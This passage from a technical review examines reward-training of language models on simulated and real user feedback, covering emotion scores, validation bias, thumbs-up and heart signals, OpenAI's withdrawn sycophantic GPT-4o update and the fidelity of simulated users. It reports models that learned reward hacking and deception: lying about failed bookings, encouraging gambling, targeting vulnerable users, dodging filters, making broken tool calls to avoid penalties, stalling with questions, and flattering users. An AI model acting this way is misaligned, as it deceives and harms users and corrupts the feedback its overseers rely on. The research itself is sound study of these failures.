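|---|---|---|
| Standard user, direct replies | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Standard user, written reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harsher user, direct replies | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Harsher user, written reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Their explanation is that a weak policy rarely pleases a demanding user, so it gets too little feedback to improve. A similar problem arises with mathematics prompts so hard that no attempt succeeds. But the easier, standard user can respond well to general encouragement that misses its aim, so the policy can earn some reward without learning what the user wants.

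### Is the emotion score verifiable?

A judgement about a conversation is not a verifiable reward by the usual definition, because a language model produces the score and there is no fixed standard to compare it with. Others working on similar tasks avoid the word "verifiable". *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a companion model using learned scores for empathy and human-like style, treats the task as non-verifiable. The Kimi team also describes writing a research report as non-verifiable.

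Wang and colleagues make a serious case for the term, however. They argue that the score is consistent because the simulator always works through the same questions about the same person, and they call the result deterministic. The simulator also writes down why the score changed, which researchers can read, whereas a reward model gives only a number. Wang and colleagues hoped that a wide range of simulated users would make it harder for the policy to succeed with a single trick.

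They also checked reply length, which doesn't explain the gains. With PPO, the version that reasoned in writing started out more concise than the one that answered directly, and its replies grew longer only after its emotion scores were already high. With GRPO, its replies were shorter than the other version's for most of training.

Consistency doesn't show that a checker is right, because a checker can accept the same wrong answer every time. Gupta and Joshi's review found that errors a policy can reproduce do more damage than random ones. If DeepSeek-V3 reliably overrates a certain kind of comfort, the policy can learn to provide it, and a test that also uses DeepSeek-V3 would then count the same error as progress.

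*RLVER* cites SAGE as evidence that the emotion score matches established psychological measures. Across models, the score correlated strongly with ratings on a questionnaire about counselling relationships (0.82) and with ratings of the conversations themselves (0.79). But DeepSeek-V3 both played the user and supplied those ratings, so the correlations mainly show that its judgements are consistent with one another.

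SAGE has better evidence from people. Four annotators read 100 conversation excerpts, with the same background information as the simulator, and said whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5%. When they saw the simulator's inner thoughts and predicted mood changes, they judged them reasonable 89.5% of the time. The ranking of ten models stayed much the same when other language models played the user, with correlations of at least 0.84.

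These results support using the score to compare existing models. They are weaker support for using it as a reward, because training pushes a model toward replies that score unusually well, and those may be the ones the simulator gets wrong. The annotators also did not themselves estimate the size of each change, which the reward depends on.

*EIBench* (2026) tries to make the size of score changes less arbitrary. Its simulated user scores anger and trust, and must use written definitions to choose a small, medium or large change. It also has instructions not to forgive too quickly. These rules should make the scores steadier, but a language model still decides which definition a reply fits.

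### What the reward teaches

During RLVER training, the policy praised the user much more often, and praise increasingly raised the emotion score. Expressions of deep empathy also became more common, while advice stayed rare. Of the 500 simulated users in training, 57 wanted sincere praise and another 66 wanted to hear that they were not at fault, so praising them matched what they wanted. It would be a concern if the policy also learned to reassure people who wanted something else, but these changes alone don't show whether it did.

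Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested this by retraining the same Qwen model in RLVER's environment, with Qwen3.6 as the simulated user. They varied only the share of users who wanted validation, from none to 50%. RLVER's own mix has 24.6%, the 123 users just mentioned. They then gave the retrained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts.

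Before training, the model told 34% of the writers at fault that they had done nothing wrong, and named no fault of theirs. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised this rate by 3 to 4 points, while training without such users left it almost unchanged. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong gave writers no measurable protection. Across the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points for writers at fault who asked and by 13 points for those who didn't.

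The policy might have become worse at recognizing fault, or it might have become readier to clear everyone. To separate these, Zhang, Xie and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the share of blameless writers that the model clears, and $F$ is the share of writers at fault that it clears. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it clears writers more readily. The untrained model had $H = 0.61$ and $F = 0.34$, so its $d'$ was about 0.69. If the shares rose to 0.76 and 0.50, $d'$ would stay about the same while $c$ fell by about 0.42.

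The experiment produced much the same pattern. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46, while $d'$ rose slightly. The policy still distinguished who was at fault as well as before, but it told people they had done nothing wrong on weaker evidence. Users' aims were hidden during training, so the policy learned a compromise that suited the mix of users. When the aims were visible, it mostly reassured the users who wanted reassurance and became stricter with the rest.

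Most of the effect remained when the reward was a model's rating of the whole conversation instead of the emotion score. The model didn't see the user's aim or emotion score, but the effect probably remained because the rating still reflected how the user reacted. This suggests a wider problem with training on users' approval, including real users' approval.

The change did not show up on EQ-Bench 3, an existing test of emotional intelligence. The untrained model scored 50.3 and the retrained ones between 48 and 58, with no pattern by type of user. Those small differences also raise doubts about how far the large gains on the Sentient Benchmark carry over to other tests, although the retraining was lighter than Tencent's. Zhang, Xie and colleagues could also use six of the models that Tencent and others had already released. Of the writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty, five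 of the six models cleared more of blame than their base models did. For RLVER's GRPO version, the increase was only 3 to 6 points, depending on the judge.

Judge models applied these labels, and two people checked 150 replies. When both people agreed on a label, the judge models gave the same one at least 96% of the time. Reddit's verdicts are opinions, and the controlled experiment covers mainly one small model and one family of simulators, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

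### What evidence from people would decide it

A better test of the emotion score would use people with problems of their own. They would talk to versions of the policy from different points in training, without knowing which was which, and rate how they felt after each reply. The simulator would score the same conversations. If people's ratings kept rising along with the simulated ones, the score would be a good measure of how people feel, even when the policy is trained to raise it. If people's ratings levelled off or fell while the simulated ones kept rising, the policy would be exploiting the simulator.

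The study would also have to follow up weeks later, since a reply that comforts someone at first can still harm them later. Some conversations should involve a clear mistake by the person seeking support, to check whether the policy still points it out when asked. Good results would validate the emotion score, much as testing validates a questionnaire. The score would still depend on a language model's judgement, and researchers would need to repeat the comparison whenever they changed the simulator or trained the policy much further.

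## What happens when the user's approval is the reward?

Companies that run chatbots constantly collect users' reactions. A program can easily record when users press a thumbs-up button, complain in their next message or come back the next day. These records resemble verifiable rewards in that no language model has to judge the conversation, but the program verifies only the user's reaction. It has no fixed standard for checking the reply itself, and users can approve of a reply that is wrong.

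Suppose the model tells the traveller that it has booked a €90 flight to Lisbon. The traveller will probably be pleased and give a thumbs-up within seconds, whether or not the booking exists. If it doesn't, the traveller finds out at the airport weeks later, and that never reaches the training data.

Real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions to the model. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people had sent personal messages that the model wrote for them and later regretted it. Approval is therefore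 a poor way to detect harm, although the ratings don't show which part of a conversation people liked.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

An early experiment shows what can happen when training pursues such approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users in four settings:

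| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | Any reply that didn't mention the failed booking | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Users who took the risk enjoyed it and gave higher ratings | To play down the dangers |
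| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, and repeated the process with the updated model. The original model had safety training and rarely behaved badly, except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the software always failed and the user couldn't see the error, so the model got higher ratings for lying than for telling the truth.

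In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most of the users resistant to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by notes on their background and character, which came with each message. If $q(z)$ is the share of users with background $z$, the average reward is

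$$\sum_z q(z)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid z]$$

The policy sees $z$, so it can maximise each term separately. A small $q(z)$ may slow learning, but it doesn't change which reply gets the highest reward from that group. Targeting persisted even when the notes didn't describe the users as gullible. Zhang, Xie and colleagues later saw a similar split in RLVER's environment when the policy could see users' aims.

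The remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, reduced the harm only slightly. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, it still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

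Scores on existing tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often changed little after training, and did not change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data improved the scores even where the harmful behaviour remained.

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all their users were simulated, with preferences set by the prompts. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on longer ones, of up to ten turns, was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The experiment shows that this kind of reward can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often feedback from real users would.

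### Hearts from real users

Later evidence from a deployed chatbot is less dramatic. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people can add to replies from Meta's assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict which ones would. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on predicted hearts together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million real prompts each:

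| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. The model became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight exploited this by sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original, which is unhelpful when the assistant still needs information such as the user's budget.

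Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals. They don't report the kind of manipulation seen in the simulations, but they averaged their measurements over all users or broad types of use, which could miss harm to a small group.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), directly rewarding replies that kept the conversation going tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because such messages provoked an answer. Rewarding signs of joy as well as length cut controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

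### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or report testing each change separately, so the thumbs data probably contributed but hasn't been established as the sole cause.

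Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials use thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they were likely to favour the same agreeable replies that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it.

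The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI responded to the model's behaviour by changing its standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, and planned an optional early-testing phase. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret a reply, but a user who never discovers a mistake can stay satisfied for a long time.

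### Learning from what users write

A written complaint can contain much more information than a thumbs-down, and people complain far more often than they praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the reply, while 1.25% expressed praise. *WildReward* (2026) uses a narrower definition and classifies 17% of follow-up messages as negative feedback and 82% as neutral.

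Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its unsatisfactory replies using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. On conversations held back from training, a judge model picked the trained model's replies over ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5%. In a study with ten people, the trained model beat the untrained Llama model 72.6% of the time.

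Much of this gain didn't depend on the users' feedback. A model trained on new replies written without seeing the complaint had a 46.3% win rate. Filtering mattered even more. When Jin and colleagues left out the reward models that selected good rewrites, the improvement fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The users' feedback helped, but the method still relied heavily on learned judgements of quality.

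Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid a separate reward model. They compare the probability of each token in a reply before and after the model sees the user's next message:

$$A_i = \log\frac{p_i'}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the conversation so far and the earlier part of the reply, and $p_i'$ is its probability given the user's next message as well. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 0.60 to 0.15, the word's advantage is $\log(0.15/0.60) = -1.39$, and training makes the word less likely. An unrelated message, such as a new arithmetic question, barely changes the probabilities and so has little effect on training.

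They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback, then repeated the experiment with a random selection of the same size. The scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
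| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they don't come from imitating ChatGPT's replies. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate those replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

The method also adapts quickly to individual tastes. With a simulated user who preferred short, casual replies, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. A user who wanted constant agreement could presumably train the model to agree just as quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself be used to separate harmless feedback from attempts to make the model behave badly.

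### Corrections and moods

Feedback is most useful for training when it says something about the reply that could be true or false:

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "The hotel costs more than my €800 budget" | A requirement that the plan violates | The user may have misread the price |
| "Step 3 has an error" | Where to look for a mistake | The step may be correct |
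| A thumbs-up or a heart | That the user liked something | The user may like flattery or a false claim |
| A return the next day | That the service is useful or habit-forming | It doesn't identify a good reply |

Jin and colleagues tested the second kind of signal on 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. A simulated user pointed out where the mistake was, without giving the answer, and the model learned from its revised solutions. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. These tests have known answers, so the gain doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the replies. But the simulated user relied on human labels to locate the mistakes, and ordinary users would sometimes point to the wrong step.

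Even genuine complaints don't always improve training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini write better replies to WildChat requests that had drawn complaints, then trained smaller models on those replies. Mistral-7B scored 6.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when GPT-4o-mini had been shown the complaints, and 5.77 when it hadn't. But on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, showing the complaints lowered Mistral-7B's score from 51.7 to 31.8, possibly because the model learned to guess at unspoken wishes when it should have followed the instructions closely.

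Praise was even less reliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the prompts that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused. *WildReward* describes the reverse problem, in which users complain about correct refusals.

A specific correction from the user can sometimes provide a standard for checking the next response. Once the traveller mentions the €800 limit, a program can add up the prices in the next plan and compare the total with that limit. The program can't confirm that the traveller remembered the budget correctly, but it no longer has to infer success from the traveller's mood.

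Training on live use also depends on how the developer handles missing feedback. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on real interactions. It originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A reward for asking questions therefore has to depend on whether they obtain missing information or merely postpone the work.

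## How well do simulated users stand in for people?

Cursor can learn from real use because its customers already talk to its model. Most researchers don't have users like this, and reinforcement learning needs many conversations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on batches of 8,192 conversations, each with up to seven rounds. If people had written the user's messages at a minute each, one update could have taken them about 950 hours. The next update would have needed new conversations, because the model's behaviour had changed and people would have responded to it differently. Researchers therefore usually use a simulated user instead.

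### Stored conversations and live ones

Training on stored conversations requires no simulated user. The policy receives a conversation up to some point and writes the next reply, which a program or judge then scores. The user's messages can come from real people, but another model wrote the earlier replies.

If the assistant in a stored Lisbon conversation began by asking about money, the policy learns to continue from that good start. It gets no practice at recovering if it later opens a conversation by proposing the €1,400 week in July. In live training, the policy writes every reply itself and the simulated user responds to the July plan, so the policy has to deal with its own mistakes. However, a real traveller might have responded differently from the simulated one.

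Wang, Yuan and colleagues derive a bound for each kind of mismatch. Let $J$ be the expected total reward of a conversation with $H$ turns, and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for one turn. For stored conversations written by a policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$, and for live training with a simulator, they prove

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

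Here $\varepsilon_i$ measures how much the two policies' replies differ at turn $i$, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's messages differ from a person's. Each is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible next messages. For example, suppose people answer a question about their budget with a figure 90% of the time, and the simulator does so 91% of the time. If they differ in no other way, $\delta_i = |0.90-0.91|+|0.10-0.09| = 0.02$.

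The factor $H-i$ appears because an error can affect the reward for its own turn and every later one. With an error of 0.02 at each of ten turns, the second bound is 0.02 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 1.1 times the maximum reward for one turn. Over twenty turns, it is 0.02 × 210 = 4.2 times. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the bound but only doubles the total reward available, so the possible error rises from 11% to 21% of that total.

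RLVR usually gives a reward only at the end, and the same proof then yields a smaller bound. The early errors still add up, but there is only one reward for them to distort:

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\delta_i$$

This comes to 0.2 over ten turns and 0.4 over twenty, so the bound grows in proportion to the conversation's length. The bound for stored conversations shrinks in the same way. Wang, Yuan and colleagues emphasize quadratic growth, but their experiment gives a reward only at the end, so the linear bound applies.

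Neither version predicts how much performance a real system will lose. A person and a simulator rarely word a message identically, so $\delta_i$ can be close to its maximum of 2 even when their messages mean the same thing. The bound is then too loose to be useful. The error also changes during training, because $\delta_i$ is an average over the conversations the current policy would have with people. A simulator that responds realistically to the original policy can become unrealistic when the policy learns new kinds of replies.

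### Testing live training

The experiment used two tasks. In MATH-Chat, the model helps a simulated student with hard problems from MATH, and a judge model compares the final answer with the known one. In MediumDocEdit-Chat, the user gives vague instructions for editing a document. A program scores the result with BLEU, which measures how closely the edited document's wording matches a reference text.

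Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT with GRPO, using groups of 32 rollouts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played the user, either with role-playing instructions alone (the plain simulator) or after fine-tuning on example conversations (the tuned one). Each test had 200 cases. The scores are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation after each:

| Training | MATH-Chat accuracy (%) | Document editing (BLEU) |
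|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Stored conversations | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Live, plain simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Live, tuned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

Live training improved mathematics even with the plain simulator, but it made the model worse at document editing than before training and increased its average output there from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. Wang, Yuan and colleagues blame simulators that accept flawed work or give away the answer too early. Leaked answers are the more likely cause here, because BLEU doesn't depend on the user's opinion, so accepting a bad edit could not earn a reward by itself. The simulator can see the reference text, and the policy may have learned to rely on hints that the test user did not give.

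Tuning the simulator prevented this harm, but its other benefits are less certain. On MATH-Chat, the tuned simulator's 2.2-point gain over the plain one is about four problems out of 200, less than the plain simulator's variation between runs. On document editing, live training with the tuned simulator scored only 0.8 points higher than training on stored conversations.

The paper's main text describes the tuning data as real human interaction, but according to an appendix, a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in all 1,860 mathematics conversations and all 16,028 editing conversations. The same model played the user in the tests. Tuning therefore made the training user more like the test user, which probably explains some of the gain. The experiment doesn't establish that either simulated user behaves like a person.

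### A policy that overfits to its simulated user

A policy can come to depend on one simulator's habits even when a program computes the reward correctly. In *LOGIGEN*, a paper on a system for generating customer-service tasks, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards based on the state of a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in two training runs, one at temperature 0.1, which made its messages predictable, and one at 1.0, which made them more varied.

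The policy trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher rewards. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in tests, that policy's score on shop tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, so testing only with the training simulator would have hidden the drop. The policy trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually outscored the other policy.

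Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first policy had learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. In their main result, the finished 32-billion-parameter model completed 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the original Qwen model. This result also calls for some caution, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test.

### How simulated users differ from people

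Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people, who role-played the customers in all 165 tasks. Three different people attempted each task. GPT-5.2 was the service agent both in these runs and in separate runs with 31 simulated customers.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Most general-purpose models made easier customers, and with some of them the agent's success rate reached 77.8%. GPT-4o's messages show some of the differences:

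| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give too much information at once. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator would also give an email address, an order number and a date. A policy trained with such a simulator gets little practice at asking for missing details.

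To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by how close its rate is to the human one. If $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o's politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 48. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other scores: whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

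Better instructions did not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect their findings, some behaviours became more human, but the model's index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Agents may succeed even more often when newer models play the customer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4 to 84.4% with three frontier models in that role, compared with the same 63.6% for people. However, its agent is GPT-5.5. If the human figure comes from the experiment with GPT-5.2, the better agent explains part of the gap.

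Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

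Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also often disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants weren't necessarily right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. This version of τ-bench also has known errors in its tasks and checks. But the check can fail a conversation because the customer accepted a reasonable alternative that left the database in a different state from the expected one. The check works best when customers stick to the script, which real customers often don't.

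### Training a model to play the user

Assistant models learn to be thorough and cooperative, which makes it hard for them to imitate an impatient customer. Researchers can instead fine-tune a model on the user's side of real conversations, but the resulting simulator often loses track of its task. If the simulated traveller doesn't mention the €800 limit, the program will reject a plan that was sensible given the information the model had.

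Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, try to correct this with reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on user messages from WildChat, then trained it with GRPO on the reward

$$r = q\,(c+n+e)$$

The quality check $q$ is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. The coverage $c$ is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys. The ending score $e$ is +0.2 for stopping once it has conveyed everything and −0.2 for stopping too soon. The naturalness score $n$ is 1 if a small model trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones, called the detector, classifies the messages as a real user's.

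The simulator learned to fool a fixed detector within 75 steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. They tested the result with three other detectors, and counted a conversation as natural if it fooled at least one. A valid conversation also had to pass the quality check, end properly and convey at least 80% of the details:

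| Source of the naturalness score | Natural conversations (%) | Valid conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| None | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| Fixed detector | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Judge model's mark from 1 to 5 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Judge model's comparison with a real conversation | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| Regularly retrained detector | 71.8 | 46.2 |

Rewarding naturalness with a fixed detector or a judge model made the simulator less natural than using no naturalness reward. The final version, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations more than three times as often as the best simulator released by others, which did so 14.1% of the time. The rate was 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol following role-playing instructions and 80.2% for real conversations.

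The gain came mainly from the simulator staying on task. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 rated the simulator's messages as 9.4% likely to be real on average, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. The simulator also still struggled with complicated tasks. Its share of valid conversations fell from 91% when the user had one detail to convey to 13% when there were seven, while the share for real conversations fell only from 88% to 82%. The simulator is therefore least reliable on tasks with many details, which multi-turn training needs.

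*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* takes a different approach to naturalness. In this work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a judge model a real person's message and a simulated one, along with earlier messages from the same person. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message looks more authentic, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

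Scores above 5 add no further reward. In early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than messages from real people, and the cap reduces the incentive to do this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and then asked 360 people to pick out the real message. In chat conversations, people chose the simulated one 57% of the time, compared with 49% when the simulator had only been fine-tuned. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. The chat result is slightly above the 50% that an exact imitation would get, so the simulator may still exaggerate the features people expect in a human message. The test also covered only one message at a time, so it couldn't show whether the simulator gives away information too early over a whole conversation. This may help explain why a judge model worked here but not for Gul and colleagues,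 who scored entire conversations.

Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, a 9-billion-parameter simulator from Meta, on conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They also identified 13 awkward habits in these records, such as changing the requirements bit by bit or not fully answering a clarifying question, and rewarded the simulator for showing them at suitable moments. On RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones, MIMESIS scored 94.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6.

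### Do realistic users train better assistants?

A simulator can resemble people and still train an assistant poorly. RLVER's harsher simulated user, for example, gave worse results than the standard one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the simulator's effect on training directly by changing only the simulator and then having people use the trained assistants.

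They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in conversations of up to five turns. Two judge models scored each conversation. Every simulator used the same 14-billion-parameter model, which was either given role-playing instructions or fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages. In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at each of at least five turns.

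| Simulator in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench (%) | Win rate with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-playing after a real opening message | 59.9 | – |
| Role-playing with varied personalities | 61.3 | – |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 68.4 | 58.1 |

People had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the role-playing simulator. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both, by a modest margin. WildBench may favour that assistant because the benchmark's tasks come from WildChat, the source of the simulator's training data, but the human study does not have this problem.

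Larger role-playing models brought no significant improvement, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns human habits more accurately when it has human data, but only becomes more fluent without it.

The same fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator produced valid conversations only 14.1% of the time in the tests by Gul and colleagues. It often left out part of its task, yet it trained the better assistant. That makes sense for open-ended writing, where judge models can reward a helpful reply to an incomplete request. A program that checks the final result against every requirement can fail the assistant for missing one that the simulator left out, so a simulator for verifiable rewards probably needs to follow its task more closely.

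Studies with people are expensive, but changing the simulator at test time can reveal some of the same weaknesses. One assistant had trained with the role-playing simulator and another with the fine-tuned simulator. When the role-playing simulator played the user, they scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. The first assistant's drop resembles the one in LOGIGEN when GPT-4.1 replaced the familiar customer.

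MIMESIS works well as a simulated user for training agents, judged by this kind of test. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both in eight of UserRL's environments with nine unfamiliar simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. The gain ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

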